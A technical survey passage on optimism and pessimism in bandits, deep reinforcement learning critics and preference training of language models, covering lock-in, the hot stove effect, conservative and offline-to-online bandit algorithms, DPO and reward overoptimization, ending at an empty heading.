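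The criterion discounts failures to find a good arm that has very few samples, which is the mistake a pessimistic rule makes. The result therefore describes when pessimism works more than it shows that pessimism is right, and Xiao and colleagues call it a characterization. Pessimism isn't the right rule for every fixed dataset, but it is a sensible default when the dataset probably covers a good option or when doing worse than current practice would be especially harmful.

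A very good record can make pessimism unnecessary. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* studies how LCB performs as records range from expert decisions to even coverage of all options. According to Sentenac and colleagues, this 2021 paper shows that LCB adapts optimally across most of the range in bandits, but not when the best arm makes up more than half of the record. In that case, an agent can ignore the rewards and play the most-played arm, and its expected loss falls exponentially with the amount of data.

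### How the pessimist gets stuck

Suppose the two-arm agent keeps acting, and A's true mean is 0.60 but B's is 0.80. The agent starts with lower bounds of 0.46 for A and −0.13 for B, so it pulls A. Each pull adds a sample for A and none for B. After 10,000 rounds, A's lower bound has risen to about 0.59 and B's is still −0.13. The agent has lost 0.20 per round, or 2,000 units of reward, and will keep losing at that rate forever.

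This is lock-in, and even four perfect rewards from B at the start wouldn't have prevented it. The agent would keep choosing A even if A gave no reward from now on, because A's lower bound under this formula would never fall below −0.01, which is still above B's.

The optimist pulls B at once and keeps pulling it because B's average rises towards 0.80. If B had been worth only 0.55, the optimist would have corrected its mistake after losing 2.5 units. The pessimist collects more data only about A, so it doesn't correct its mistake about B.

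Sentenac and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In their form of LCB, an arm's lower bound can never fall, so the agent always keeps choosing the first arm it picks online. If the least-sampled arm has four offline samples, there are problems on which LCB loses at least 0.07 per round on average, however long it runs. UCB's worst-case regret grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, which is the main reason for [switching from LCB to UCB](#) as data accumulate.

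The pessimistic agent has the same data whether B is a better action or one that leads to permanent zero reward. By not trying B, it loses 2,000 units in this example, but the same choice would protect it in the other case. A rule based only on lower bounds can't avoid the loss without giving up that protection.

Lock-in also happens without pessimism. If B's rewards were 0 or 1 with a mean of 0.80, a greedy agent would see two successes or fewer in four samples 18% of the time. It would then start on A and leave only if A's average later fell below B's. The greedy agent gets stuck because its samples were unlucky, but a strongly pessimistic agent can get stuck even after good ones. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) proves that when agents in a sequence each choose one arm using their predecessors' results, with some probability all but a few choose the bad arm. This holds for both optimistic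 and pessimistic agents, provided that their estimates stay within moderately narrow confidence intervals.

### The hot stove effect

Someone who burns a hand on a stove may avoid stoves from then on, and so never learn that most of them are cold. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) named this the hot stove effect and used it to explain why people and organizations seem averse to risk and change. They show that this aversion, which researchers usually attribute to attitudes or culture, can arise simply because learners repeat whatever has succeeded. This biases them against risky and novel options that look worse at first than they are.

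Avoiding an option after a loss can bias a learner's estimate of it downward. Suppose an option pays +1 or −1 with equal probability, so its true mean is 0. A learner tries it once, tries it a second time only if the first try paid +1, and estimates the mean by averaging the payoffs it has seen. Half of such learners end with an estimate of −1, a quarter with 0 and a quarter with +1. Their average estimate is −0.25, although none of them processed its data pessimistically.

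A learner can underestimate an option without avoiding it completely. Denrell (2024) proves this in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* for a broad class of learners who take fewer samples after a bad start. If the learner above takes one more sample after a loss and three more after a win, its average belief is still negative, at −0.125. A firm can develop the same bias if it hires fewer graduates from a university after some disappoint. The bias disappears if the learner fixes the number of samples in advance, and it fades as samples accumulate. Bayesian learners have correct beliefs on average, but most of them still underestimate the option, because those with low opinions of it stop sampling early.

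### Ambiguity-averse experimentation

Economists study this kind of deliberate caution as ambiguity aversion, a dislike of options whose probabilities are unknown. Its extreme form, the maxmin criterion, is pessimism over a set of models. The agent rates each action by its lowest expected payoff across the models it considers possible, then picks the action with the highest rating.

Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2015), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty*, show how a pessimistic player can fail to learn that a risky option is better on average. The player repeatedly meets new opponents and can either take a sure payoff of, say, 1.2 or play one of two games in which it guesses heads or tails. A correct guess pays 2 in the low-stakes game and 4 in the high-stakes game, while a wrong guess pays 1 and 0 respectively. Half of the opponents play heads, so the games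 are worth 1.5 and 2 on average. A maxmin player that doesn't know this compares the games' worst cases, 1 and 0, with the sure 1.2. It takes the sure payoff every time and never observes what an opponent plays. Its beliefs remain consistent with everything it has seen, but it earns 0.8 less per round on average than it would in the high-stakes game.

Less extreme aversion can have a similar effect. A player who has spent years in the low-stakes game knows it is worth 1.5, and may prefer that to a high-stakes game of unknown value. Battigalli and colleagues prove that the set of stable outcomes like these grows as ambiguity aversion increases. The example doesn't allow players to decide their guess by tossing a coin, which would guarantee an average of 2 in the high-stakes game whatever the opponents did.

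Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2019) argue in *Learning and self-confirming long-run biases* that ambiguity aversion makes even agents who value future payoffs and plan their experiments more likely to end up in "certainty traps", because the actions they can learn from are the ones whose payoffs are ambiguous. In Li (2019), *The K-armed bandit problem with multiple priors*, the incentive to try an arm falls as that arm becomes more ambiguous and rises as the other arms do.

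*Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem* (Pourbabaee, 2021) calculates how confident an agent must be before it tries an ambiguous arm, such as a new medical treatment. The required confidence rises with the agent's aversion to ambiguity. It rises further if an expert provides separate, unambiguous information about the new arm, presumably because the agent then has less need to experiment.

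Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. Anderson (2012) finds that ambiguity-averse agents appear to undervalue what they could learn by experimenting, yet will pay more than ambiguity-neutral agents for information about the arms. *Behavioral Models of Strategies in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, a Caltech thesis, reports experiments in which subjects showed both patterns, which risk aversion alone doesn't explain. However, the subjects' errors didn't respond to small changes in the arms' mean and variance the way ambiguity aversion predicts, so the experiments only partly confirm ambiguity aversion as the explanation.

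### When a pessimist keeps learning

A pessimistic agent can escape lock-in if it receives data about B whichever arm it chooses. Battigalli and colleagues (2019) call this own-action independence of feedback. For example, an investor can see the price of shares they don't own. If the two-arm agent saw a reward from both arms every round, and the new rewards averaged 0.60 for A and 0.80 for B, B's lower bound would overtake A's after 20 rounds.

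Generalizing from tried options to untried ones can also work if it predicts that the untried option is better. Suppose A and B are doses of 0.6 and 0.8 of the same drug, and the agent knows that the mean reward is proportional to the dose. A's lower bound of 0.46 then implies a lower bound of 0.62 for B, so the pessimist switches to B without trying it again. Knowing only that the two means differ by at most 0.1 wouldn't be enough, since B's implied lower bound would always be 0.1 below A's. The safety of the switch also depends on the assumption of proportionality, which may fail at higher doses.

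Otherwise, something other than the lower bounds has to make the agent try B, such as random exploration, a temporary switch to optimism or a mentor who chooses B. If the agent starts trying B at the beginning, 18 pulls averaging 0.80 are enough to bring B's lower bound above A's. If it has already pulled A so many times that A's lower bound is almost 0.60, it needs 52 such pulls of B. Denrell and March find that slower or less precise learning also makes people try more new and risky options, but they stay longer with bad ones.

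## Moving from pessimism to optimism as data accumulates

The value of trying B depends on how many rounds follow. Sentenac and colleagues study an agent that starts with a fixed dataset and then acts for $T$ rounds, adding each reward to its data. This is the offline problem when $T = 1$, and it becomes ordinary online learning as $T$ grows.

Suppose again that arm A is worth 0.60. If B is worth 0.40 and its new rewards match that average, B's upper bound falls below A's after 16 pulls, over which the optimist loses 3.2 units of reward. The optimist still pulls B occasionally, because A's interval keeps narrowing too. If B is worth 0.80, the optimist earns 0.20 more per round than the pessimist, which stays locked in to A. The table shows the optimist's total gain or loss relative to the pessimist.

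| Rounds | B is worth 0.40 | B is worth 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2.0 | +2.0 |
| 100 | −4.2 | +20 |
| 1,000 | −6.6 | +200 |
| 10,000 | −8.4 | +2,000 |

If these are the only two possibilities, an agent with ten rounds left should try B only if B is more likely than not to be the better arm. With a thousand rounds left, a 5% chance is enough.

### Two kinds of regret

Sentenac and colleagues measure regret against the best arm, and also against the logging policy:

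$$R^{\log}(T) = T\mu_0 - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_{I(t)},$$

where $\mu_0$ is the logging policy's mean reward. This second regret is negative if the agent does better than the policy it replaced.

When regret is measured against the best arm, UCB's worst case is within logarithmic factors of the lowest any algorithm can achieve, at every horizon and for every mix of offline samples. LCB's worst-case regret grows linearly with the horizon because of lock-in. If regret against the best arm were the only measure, the agent could use UCB from the first round.

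UCB can have high regret against the logging policy when the offline data cover the arms unevenly. For example, if the data cover every arm well except one, UCB with a single round to play pulls that arm, even if the others include a good one. If all $m$ offline samples come from one arm, UCB's worst-case regret against the logging policy grows like $\sqrt{KT}$ for $T$ up to $Km$. LCB's is at most about $T/\sqrt{m}$, ignoring constants and logarithms, so LCB has the better guarantee until $T$ reaches roughly $Km$. If the data cover all arms evenly, UCB has the better guarantee on both measures of regret.

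### Exploring with saved reward

An agent can limit its losses against a baseline by exploring only with reward it has already saved. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe a fictional company that wants to test new web pages but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue at any point. If $\mu_0$ now stands for the mean reward of the default arm and $\varepsilon$ for the fraction the company can lose, the requirement is

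$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{I(s)} \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)\,\mu_0\,t \quad\text{for every round } t.$$

The budget is the amount by which the left side exceeds the right. In each round, their algorithm, Conservative UCB, optimistically chooses the arm with the highest upper bound as its candidate. It then calculates what the budget would be after pulling that arm, pessimistically valuing every pull at its arm's lower bound. If the result isn't negative, it pulls the arm, and otherwise it pulls the default.

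Let A be the default, with a known mean of 0.60, and let $\varepsilon$ be 0.1. Each pull of A adds 0.06 to the budget. B's lower bound is zero after trimming, so the agent needs a budget of 0.54 to try it, which takes nine pulls of A. If B does well, its lower bound rises and further pulls use less of the budget. The agent also revalues its earlier pulls of B at the new bound, which restores part of the budget. Once the bound exceeds 0.54, each pull of B adds to the budget.

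A simpler method, BudgetFirst, plays the default until it has saved enough to cover UCB's worst possible losses, then runs UCB. This multiplies the guaranteed regret by about $1/(\varepsilon\mu_0)$, which is 20 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\mu_0 = 0.5$. Conservative UCB instead adds a term of order $KL/(\varepsilon\mu_0)$ to UCB's usual regret, where $L$ grows only logarithmically with time. Wu and colleagues prove that added regret of about this size is unavoidable in the worst case, even if the constraint applies only in the final round. If an adversary chooses the rewards, the added term in their guarantee grows with the square of $1/(\varepsilon\mu_0)$, and they leave open whether this is necessary.

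Another simulation had a default arm worth 0.5, a better arm worth 0.6 and three arms worth 0.4. With a 10% allowance, Conservative UCB's average regret eventually came close to that of unconstrained UCB. An earlier algorithm, Unbalanced MOSS, had lower regret because it explored early, but it broke the constraint in the first rounds.

The constraint applies to expected rewards and holds only with high probability, so bad luck can still push actual revenue below the limit. The method also depends on a pull losing at most one round's baseline reward. If trying B could bankrupt the company, no amount of saving would cover the loss. Later work keeps this structure. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) lets the agent see information such as a user's features before it chooses, and *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) gives a general framework for several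 kinds of bandit.

### Borrowing against later rounds

Conservative UCB has to build up a budget before it can explore, so it explores late. Sentenac and colleagues propose an algorithm called OTO (for offline-to-online), which adapts the budget to also count rounds the agent hasn't played yet. The agent can then explore at the start, when it has the most time to use the results.

OTO measures its spending with $\beta$, the uncertainty about the logging policy's value, which is 0.31 in the two-arm example. A tuning parameter $\alpha$ sets how freely it explores. Its benchmark $\gamma$ is the highest lower bound in the offline data, minus $\alpha\beta$. In each round $t$, it does the following:

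1. It finds the UCB arm $U(t)$ and the LCB arm $L(t)$ from all the data so far.
2. It calculates the budget
$$B(t) = \sum_i T_i^U\,(\underline{\mu}_i - \gamma) + (\underline{\mu}_{U(t)} - \gamma) + (T^L + T - t)\,\alpha\beta,$$
where $\underline{\mu}_i$ is arm $i$'s lower bound, $T_i^U$ is the number of times it has pulled arm $i$ as the UCB arm, and $T^L$ is the number of LCB pulls so far.
3. It pulls $U(t)$ if the budget is positive, and $L(t)$ otherwise.

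The first term is a cautious estimate of what past exploration earned relative to the benchmark, and the second is the same estimate for the pull under consideration. The third term adds $\alpha\beta$ for every LCB pull already made and every remaining round, because an LCB pull beats the benchmark by at least that much in expectation.

With $\alpha = 0.2$, the credit in the two-arm example is about 0.063 a round and the benchmark is about 0.40. B's lower bound of −0.13 is 0.53 below the benchmark, so OTO needs the credit from nine later rounds to cover one pull of B. If $T$ is nine or less, it plays A throughout. If $T$ is 100 and B's mean reward is 0.40, OTO has enough credit for all 16 pulls of B that an optimist would make before first switching to A. If B's mean reward is 0.80, its observed rewards match that average, and $T$ is 22 or more, OTO plays B in every round.

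With exactly ten rounds, OTO pulls B once and then returns to A for the other nine, whatever reward B gave, so that pull can't improve any later choice. The budget limits how much reward OTO can lose by exploring, but it doesn't measure how useful the information is.

If the agent doesn't know $T$, it starts with a guess of two rounds and doubles the guess whenever it runs out. Each doubling adds credit, so the agent explores in bursts.

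With probability at least $1 - 2T\delta$, OTO's regret against the logging policy after $t$ rounds is at most $t(1+\alpha)\beta$, or $t(1+2\alpha)\beta$ if it doesn't know the horizon. LCB's corresponding bound is about $t\beta$, so $\alpha = 0.2$ makes the guarantee 20% worse when the horizon is known. Against the best arm, OTO's regret is at most a bound like UCB's plus

$$\frac{12K\log(K/\delta)}{\alpha\beta}.$$

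A smaller $\alpha$ therefore gives more protection against doing worse than the logging policy, but weakens the guarantee against the best arm. At $\alpha = 0$, OTO is the same as LCB. The guarantees are loose for small problems. In the two-arm example, the added term is about 1,400, which is more than any agent could lose in a thousand rounds, and $\delta$ would have to be far smaller than 0.05 for the stated probability to be informative.

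### How the algorithm performed

Sentenac and colleagues tested the three rules on 20 arms, starting with 200 samples from each of ten arms and none from the other ten. The sampled arms had a mean reward of 0.50. In one problem, every unsampled arm had a mean reward of 0.25, and LCB did better than UCB over both 200 and 2,000 rounds. In the other, one unsampled arm had a mean reward of 0.75. LCB never tried it, so it averaged 0.25 less per round than the best arm would have. UCB still did worse than LCB over 200 rounds because it spent so many of them on bad arms, but it did far better over 2,000 rounds.

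When given the horizon, OTO followed UCB at first in all four cases. It then switched to LCB in the three cases where LCB was better and kept following UCB in the fourth. Without the horizon, it also ended up following UCB in the fourth case, but it lost some reward by going back to LCB during the early phases.

A second test used data from the mobile advertising company Avazu. Each arm was a model that picked one of ten ads, and the reward was 1 if the user clicked. The researchers trained a first model on randomly sampled records, simulated its use for 30,000 rounds, and trained six new models on the resulting log. On held-out data from the log, all six had lower prediction error than the first model (0.566 to 0.579, against 0.666). On a random sample of ads, all six had higher error (0.640 to 1.063, against 0.394), so a company that chose the model with the lowest error on its own log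 would have chosen a less accurate one.

When the options included a model better than the deployed one, LCB earned more clicks than UCB over 3,000 rounds, but UCB earned more over 300,000. When the deployed model was the best, LCB did better at both lengths, by a smaller margin in the longer run. With $\alpha$ at 0.3 or 1, OTO stayed close to the better rule in every case. The simulation drew rewards from a fixed table, so it didn't test whether OTO works when click rates change over time. *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits* (2026) extends the algorithm to actions that share features, where trying one action also gives the agent information about others.

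### Pessimistic critics in deep reinforcement learning

In large tasks the agent can't keep a count for every action, so deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks to generalize. In an actor-critic method, one network, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, predicts the return from them. Training pushes the actor towards actions that the critic rates highly, including those it overrates. This is the optimizer's curse again, and it gets worse because the critic's errors spread when it learns partly from its own predictions about the next state.

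TD3, a widely used method, trains two critics and learns from the lower of their predictions. If they predict returns of 10 and 14 for an action, it uses 10. The critics' disagreement is a rough measure of how little the agent knows about the action, so the lower prediction works like a lower confidence bound, though without a stated probability. Using it curbs overestimation but also steers the actor away from actions the agent knows little about, so the agent explores too little.

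This kind of pessimism is meant to improve accuracy, not safety. The methods in this section have no safety budget and are tested in simulations where a robot that falls over can start again.

*Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2021) introduces TOP, a method that lets the agent choose its degree of optimism during training. TOP values an action at the critics' mean prediction plus $\lambda$ times a measure of their disagreement. At the start of each episode, a bandit algorithm picks either $\lambda = -1$, which is more pessimistic than taking the lower prediction, or $\lambda = 0$, the plain mean. The mean counts as optimistic because critics tend to overestimate. After the episode, the bandit's feedback is the change in total reward from the previous episode. The critics also predict the whole distribution of returns,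 so that TOP can represent randomness in the returns separately from lack of knowledge about them.

TOP scored significantly higher than TD3 on six of seven simulated control tasks, with ten runs of a million steps on each. The bandit accounted for only part of the gain. On HalfCheetah, a running task, TD3 scored 9,566, TD3 with only the distributional critics scored 11,170, TD3 with only the bandit scored 12,477, and TOP scored 13,144. Adding TOP to a method called RAD also improved scores after 100,000 steps on all six tasks tested in which the agent sees only images, for example from 499 to 674 on Cheetah Run.

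The best degree of optimism changed differently during training depending on the task. TOP became more optimistic on Humanoid and more pessimistic on Hopper. On Ant, it grew more pessimistic until about halfway through, then more optimistic. In bandits, a longer horizon favours optimism. But a deep learner's errors also depend on its networks and the task, so more data don't always make optimism the better choice.

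Tasdighi, Werge and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Pessimism and Optimism Dynamics in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give reason to doubt the size of TOP's gains. They found that TOP's published code used three hidden layers, although the TOP paper described two, so they reran TOP with networks matched to those of the other methods. The table compares average scores on the five tasks that both papers used.

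| Task | TD3, original | TOP, original | TD3, rerun | TOP, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,242 | 6,336 | 4,091 | 4,334 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,566 | 13,144 | 10,570 | 7,311 |
| Hopper | 3,390 | 3,688 | 1,986 | 3,367 |
| Humanoid | 5,386 | 5,899 | 5,149 | 5,332 |
| Walker2d | 4,412 | 5,111 | 4,369 | 4,317 |

In the rerun, TOP still beat TD3 on three tasks, but on HalfCheetah it went from far ahead of TD3 to far behind. The rerun used only five seeds and the scores varied widely, so it doesn't settle how well TOP works, but it suggests that network size accounted for part of the original result.

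### Separate degrees of optimism

TOP applies the same degree of optimism to the actor and the critics. USAC, a method by Tasdighi and colleagues, sets the degree separately for each, using a utility function over the critics' predictions. In a search over combinations of actor and critic settings, the best critic was as pessimistic as TD3's on four of the five tasks. The best actor was optimistic on Hopper, neutral on Walker2d and pessimistic on the other three.

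The best combinations scored at least as high as every other method, but Tasdighi and colleagues chose them after seeing the results. USAC builds on Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and uses the same pessimism in its default setting, but that setting scored 4,525 on Walker2d while SAC scored 3,757. A gap of several hundred points can therefore appear without any change in pessimism.

Nauman and Cygan (2025), in *Decoupled Policy Actor-Critic*, train two actors. The optimistic actor favours actions with a high upper bound and chooses what the agent does during training. The pessimistic actor favours actions with a high lower bound, supplies the actions from which the critics learn, and acts during evaluation. A penalty keeps the two actors from diverging too much, because otherwise the data would contain little information about the actions the pessimistic actor prefers. The method, DAC, adjusts this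 penalty and the degree of optimism automatically.

Nauman and Cygan compared DAC with five other methods, including TD3, SAC and TOP, on 30 simulated movement and manipulation tasks, all with the same network architecture. DAC reached the best competitor's final performance in 60% as many steps, and took about 15% longer to run than SAC. In tests on 15 of the tasks, using the optimistic actor for everything cut performance to 8–17% of the full method's, depending on how often the networks were updated. Removing the penalty cut it to 42–77%. They caution that DAC adds three settings to tune, and that its robustness to them may not carry over to more complex environments.

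They also show that learning from a lower bound on value is approximately the same as maximizing an exponential utility, which makes the agent risk-averse. But the risk is that the critics are wrong, not that outcomes vary by chance. DAC's optimistic actor favors actions on which the critics disagree, and these are often the actions whose consequences the agent is least able to predict. On a physical robot, the pessimistic actor would not protect the robot during training, because it doesn't choose the actions.

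## Optimism and pessimism in training language models on preferences

Training a language model on human preferences adds another source of error because the reward is an estimate. The prompt is the situation, the response is the action, and the reward should measure how good people would judge the response to be. Developers can't write down a formula for this reward, so they estimate it from people's comparisons of responses and train the model to score well on the estimate. Training is offline if it uses a fixed set of comparisons, and online if developers keep collecting comparisons of the model's latest responses.

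### From comparisons to a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a model that has already learned to imitate good responses, called the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. People, or sometimes another model, read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that response $y_1$ beats response $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

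$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88% of the time. To fit the reward, developers look for the function $r$ that makes the recorded choices most probable. If $y_+$ is the preferred response in a pair and $y_-$ the other one, this function minimizes

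$$\ell(r,\mathcal D) = -\sum_{(x,y_+,y_-)\in\mathcal D} \log\sigma\big(r(x,y_+) - r(x,y_-)\big).$$

They then train the policy to maximize

$$J(r,\pi) = \mathbb E\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The second term is a penalty for leaving the reference policy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. The policy that maximizes $J$ has an exact form,

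$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, runs this formula backwards. Any policy is the best policy for some reward, namely $r = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$. The two responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the $\log Z$ terms cancel, which leaves a loss that depends only on the policy:

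$$\ell_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\sum \log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right).$$

Developers can minimize this directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning stage. The quantity $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is called the implicit reward.

### Reward overoptimization

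The exponential in the formula for $\pi_r$ magnifies errors in the estimated reward. Suppose a response has a reference probability of 0.001 and is no better than the alternatives, but the reward model overestimates its reward by 1. With $\beta = 1$, its probability rises to only 0.27%. With $\beta = 0.1$, it rises to 96%. This is overoptimization, in which the policy's estimated reward keeps improving while its real quality stalls or falls. It is another case of the optimizer's curse, with a very large number of possible responses, almost none of which appear in the data.

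The possible damage depends on how far the policy moves into badly covered territory. If the reward model's root-mean-square error on reference responses is $e$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds its average error on the new policy's responses by

$$e\,\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^2\right]}.$$

For a policy that always gives one response with reference probability $p$, this comes to $e/\sqrt p$. An error of 0.1 on typical responses can become 3.2 on a response with reference probability 0.001.

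The expression under the root is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence, another measure of the distance between two policies. For the policy that always gives the 0.001 response, the chi-squared divergence is 999, while the KL divergence is only 6.9. The usual KL penalty is therefore small for a change in policy that could produce a very large error. Huang and colleagues proposed chi-squared preference optimization in 2024 for this reason. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (Houliston, Pace and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which gives a loss much like DPO's and, in theory, better sample efficiency both offline and online.

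DPO can also fail by making the preferred response less likely, because its loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two responses change relative to each other. Suppose both responses start with a probability of 0.001 and $\beta$ is 0.1. If training lowers the probability of the rejected response to 0.00000001 and that of the preferred one to 0.0001, the loss on that pair falls from 0.69 to 0.34, even though the preferred response is now ten times less likely.

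Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that a policy can reach the lowest possible DPO loss while putting nearly all its probability on responses that nobody has compared. The proof assumes that each response appears in only one comparison and that the policy is flexible enough to set each probability separately. Under these assumptions, the loss reaches its minimum as long as the rejected responses approach zero probability and the preferred ones keep some probability, however small. Raising $\beta$ slows the approach to such a policy but doesn't change where training ends up.

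They also work out where the probability goes for a very simple model that ignores word order. If "very good summary" beat "very bad summary", training would shift probability towards "good good good", because "good" most distinguishes the winner from the loser. Real language models are far more constrained, but other researchers have also seen the probability of preferred responses fall in practice.

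### Adding or subtracting the uncertainty

The most direct way to be optimistic or pessimistic is to adjust the estimated reward by its uncertainty $u$ before optimizing. The best policy then becomes

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y) \pm u(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

with a plus sign for optimism and a minus sign for pessimism. Houliston and colleagues use the minus sign. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses with reference probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Both have an estimated reward of 1, but the uncertainty is 0.1 for the common response and 1 for the rare one. The table shows the probability of the rare response.

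| Price of leaving the reference | Optimistic | Neutral | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ | 21% | 10% | 4% |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 40% | 10% | 1.8% |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 99.9% | 10% | 0.001% |

The choice between optimism and pessimism matters much more when $\beta$ is low. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimist would collect data almost entirely about the rare response, and the pessimist would practically never give it. The pessimist would be locked in if its later comparisons came only from its own responses.

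Houliston and colleagues also subtract $u$ in DPO, which adds $u(y_+) - u(y_-)$ to the difference between the implicit rewards. They are concerned about wrong or ambiguous labels. DPO makes its strongest updates on pairs where the policy disagrees with the label, so a wrong label causes a strong update when the policy had ranked the two responses correctly. The update has a weight of 0.88 if the policy's implicit reward is higher by 2 for the rejected response, and 0.12 if it is higher by 2 for the preferred response.

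In the two-response example, the added term reduces the weight of the first update from 0.50 to 0.29 if the rater preferred the rare, uncertain response, and raises it to 0.71 if the rater rejected that response. The term cancels out if both responses are equally uncertain, however uncertain they are. Houliston and colleagues' main method avoids this by multiplying each implicit reward by $e^{u/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is a tuning parameter. But both implicit rewards are zero at the start of training, so by their gradient formula the factor makes the update larger for uncertain responses. It weakens the update only once the policy favours the preferred response by a clear margin.

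The experiments tested these penalties by training GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, on a public dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. Uncertainty was estimated from the disagreement among several reward models. The penalized versions did better than plain DPO overall, and also gave better responses to prompts where the reward models disagreed strongly about the compared responses. Results from such a small model are weak evidence of how the penalties would work on a large one.

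An ensemble also misses any error that all its members share. *Helping or Herding?*, a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, found that ensembles of reward models reduce this kind of exploitation but don't eliminate it.

### One term with two signs

Confidence intervals are very hard to construct for a network the size of a language model. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, get around this by building optimism or pessimism into the fitting of the reward. Let $J^*(r) = \max_\pi J(r,\pi)$ be the best value that any policy could attain if $r$ were the true reward. Their method, VPO, chooses the reward that maximizes

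$$-\ell(r,\mathcal D) + s\,\alpha\,J^*(r),$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive weight, and $s$ is $+1$ for optimism and $-1$ for pessimism. Many reward functions explain the comparisons about equally well. Among these, the optimist picks one that makes the best attainable value high, and the pessimist picks one that makes it low.

Adding 100 to the reward of every response leaves all the comparison probabilities unchanged but raises $J^*$ by 100, so without a further constraint, an optimistic learner could increase its objective without limit and learn nothing. Cen and colleagues prevent this by requiring the reward to average zero over a fixed calibration distribution, $\pi_{\text{cal}}$, such as the reference policy's responses.

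This requirement also makes $J^*$ easy to calculate. From the formula for the best policy,

$$r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \beta\log Z(x).$$

Averaging the left side over the best policy's own responses gives $J^*(r)$. But the right side is the same for every response to a prompt, so averaging over any other set of responses gives the same answer. Averaging over the calibration responses, whose mean reward is zero, leaves

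$$J^*(r) = -\beta\,\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{cal}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Substituting this into the objective and dropping a constant turns the problem into minimizing

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + s\,\alpha\beta\,\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{cal}}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

With $s = +1$, the policy reduces the loss by making the calibration responses less likely, and with $s = -1$, by making them more likely. These familiar responses are worth zero on average, so the policy moves probability away from them under the optimistic assumption that much better responses exist, and keeps it on them under the pessimistic assumption that none do.

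Two other methods from 2024 fit the same pattern. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proposes XPO, which takes the optimistic sign by minimizing the DPO loss plus $\alpha$ times the sum of $\log\pi$ over responses drawn from the reference policy. Zhihan Liu, Miao Lu and colleagues use the pessimistic sign in a paper subtitled "your SFT loss is implicitly an adversarial regularizer". Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate given responses by raising their probability. If the calibration distribution consists of the preferred responses, the pessimistic term is exactly an SFT loss. It also counters the collapse described above, since cutting the probability of a preferred response by a factor of ten now adds $2.3\alpha\beta$ to that response's penalty.

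Cen and colleagues prove that the pessimistic version is equivalent to maximizing the worst-case value over a set of rewards that fit the data nearly as well as the best one. The developer doesn't have to specify that set, because $\alpha$ determines its size implicitly. A larger $\alpha$ gives the comparisons less influence, so the set contains more rewards.

VPO's pessimism differs somewhat from subtracting each response's uncertainty. If the calibration distribution is the reference policy, the pessimistic term is smallest when the policy equals the reference. In the two-response example, where the comparisons show no difference in reward, pessimistic VPO would therefore leave the rare response at 10%, while the uncertainty penalty cuts it to 4%. VPO measures every reward relative to the average for reference responses, so it treats copying the reference policy as free of risk, even if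 the rewards of some reference responses are uncertain.

The optimistic term has its own weakness because it does not specify where probability should go or when it should stop moving. With no comparisons of the two responses, the term's value falls without limit as the probability of either response approaches zero. The theoretical analyses rule this out by assumption. Cen and colleagues bound the size of the reward parameters, and Xie and colleagues bound how far any policy's probabilities can differ from the reference. Xie and colleagues also note that the optimistic term makes the loss non-convex, so training may not find its minimum, and they expect the minimum to become harder to find as $\beta$ shrinks.

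### Exploring for new comparisons

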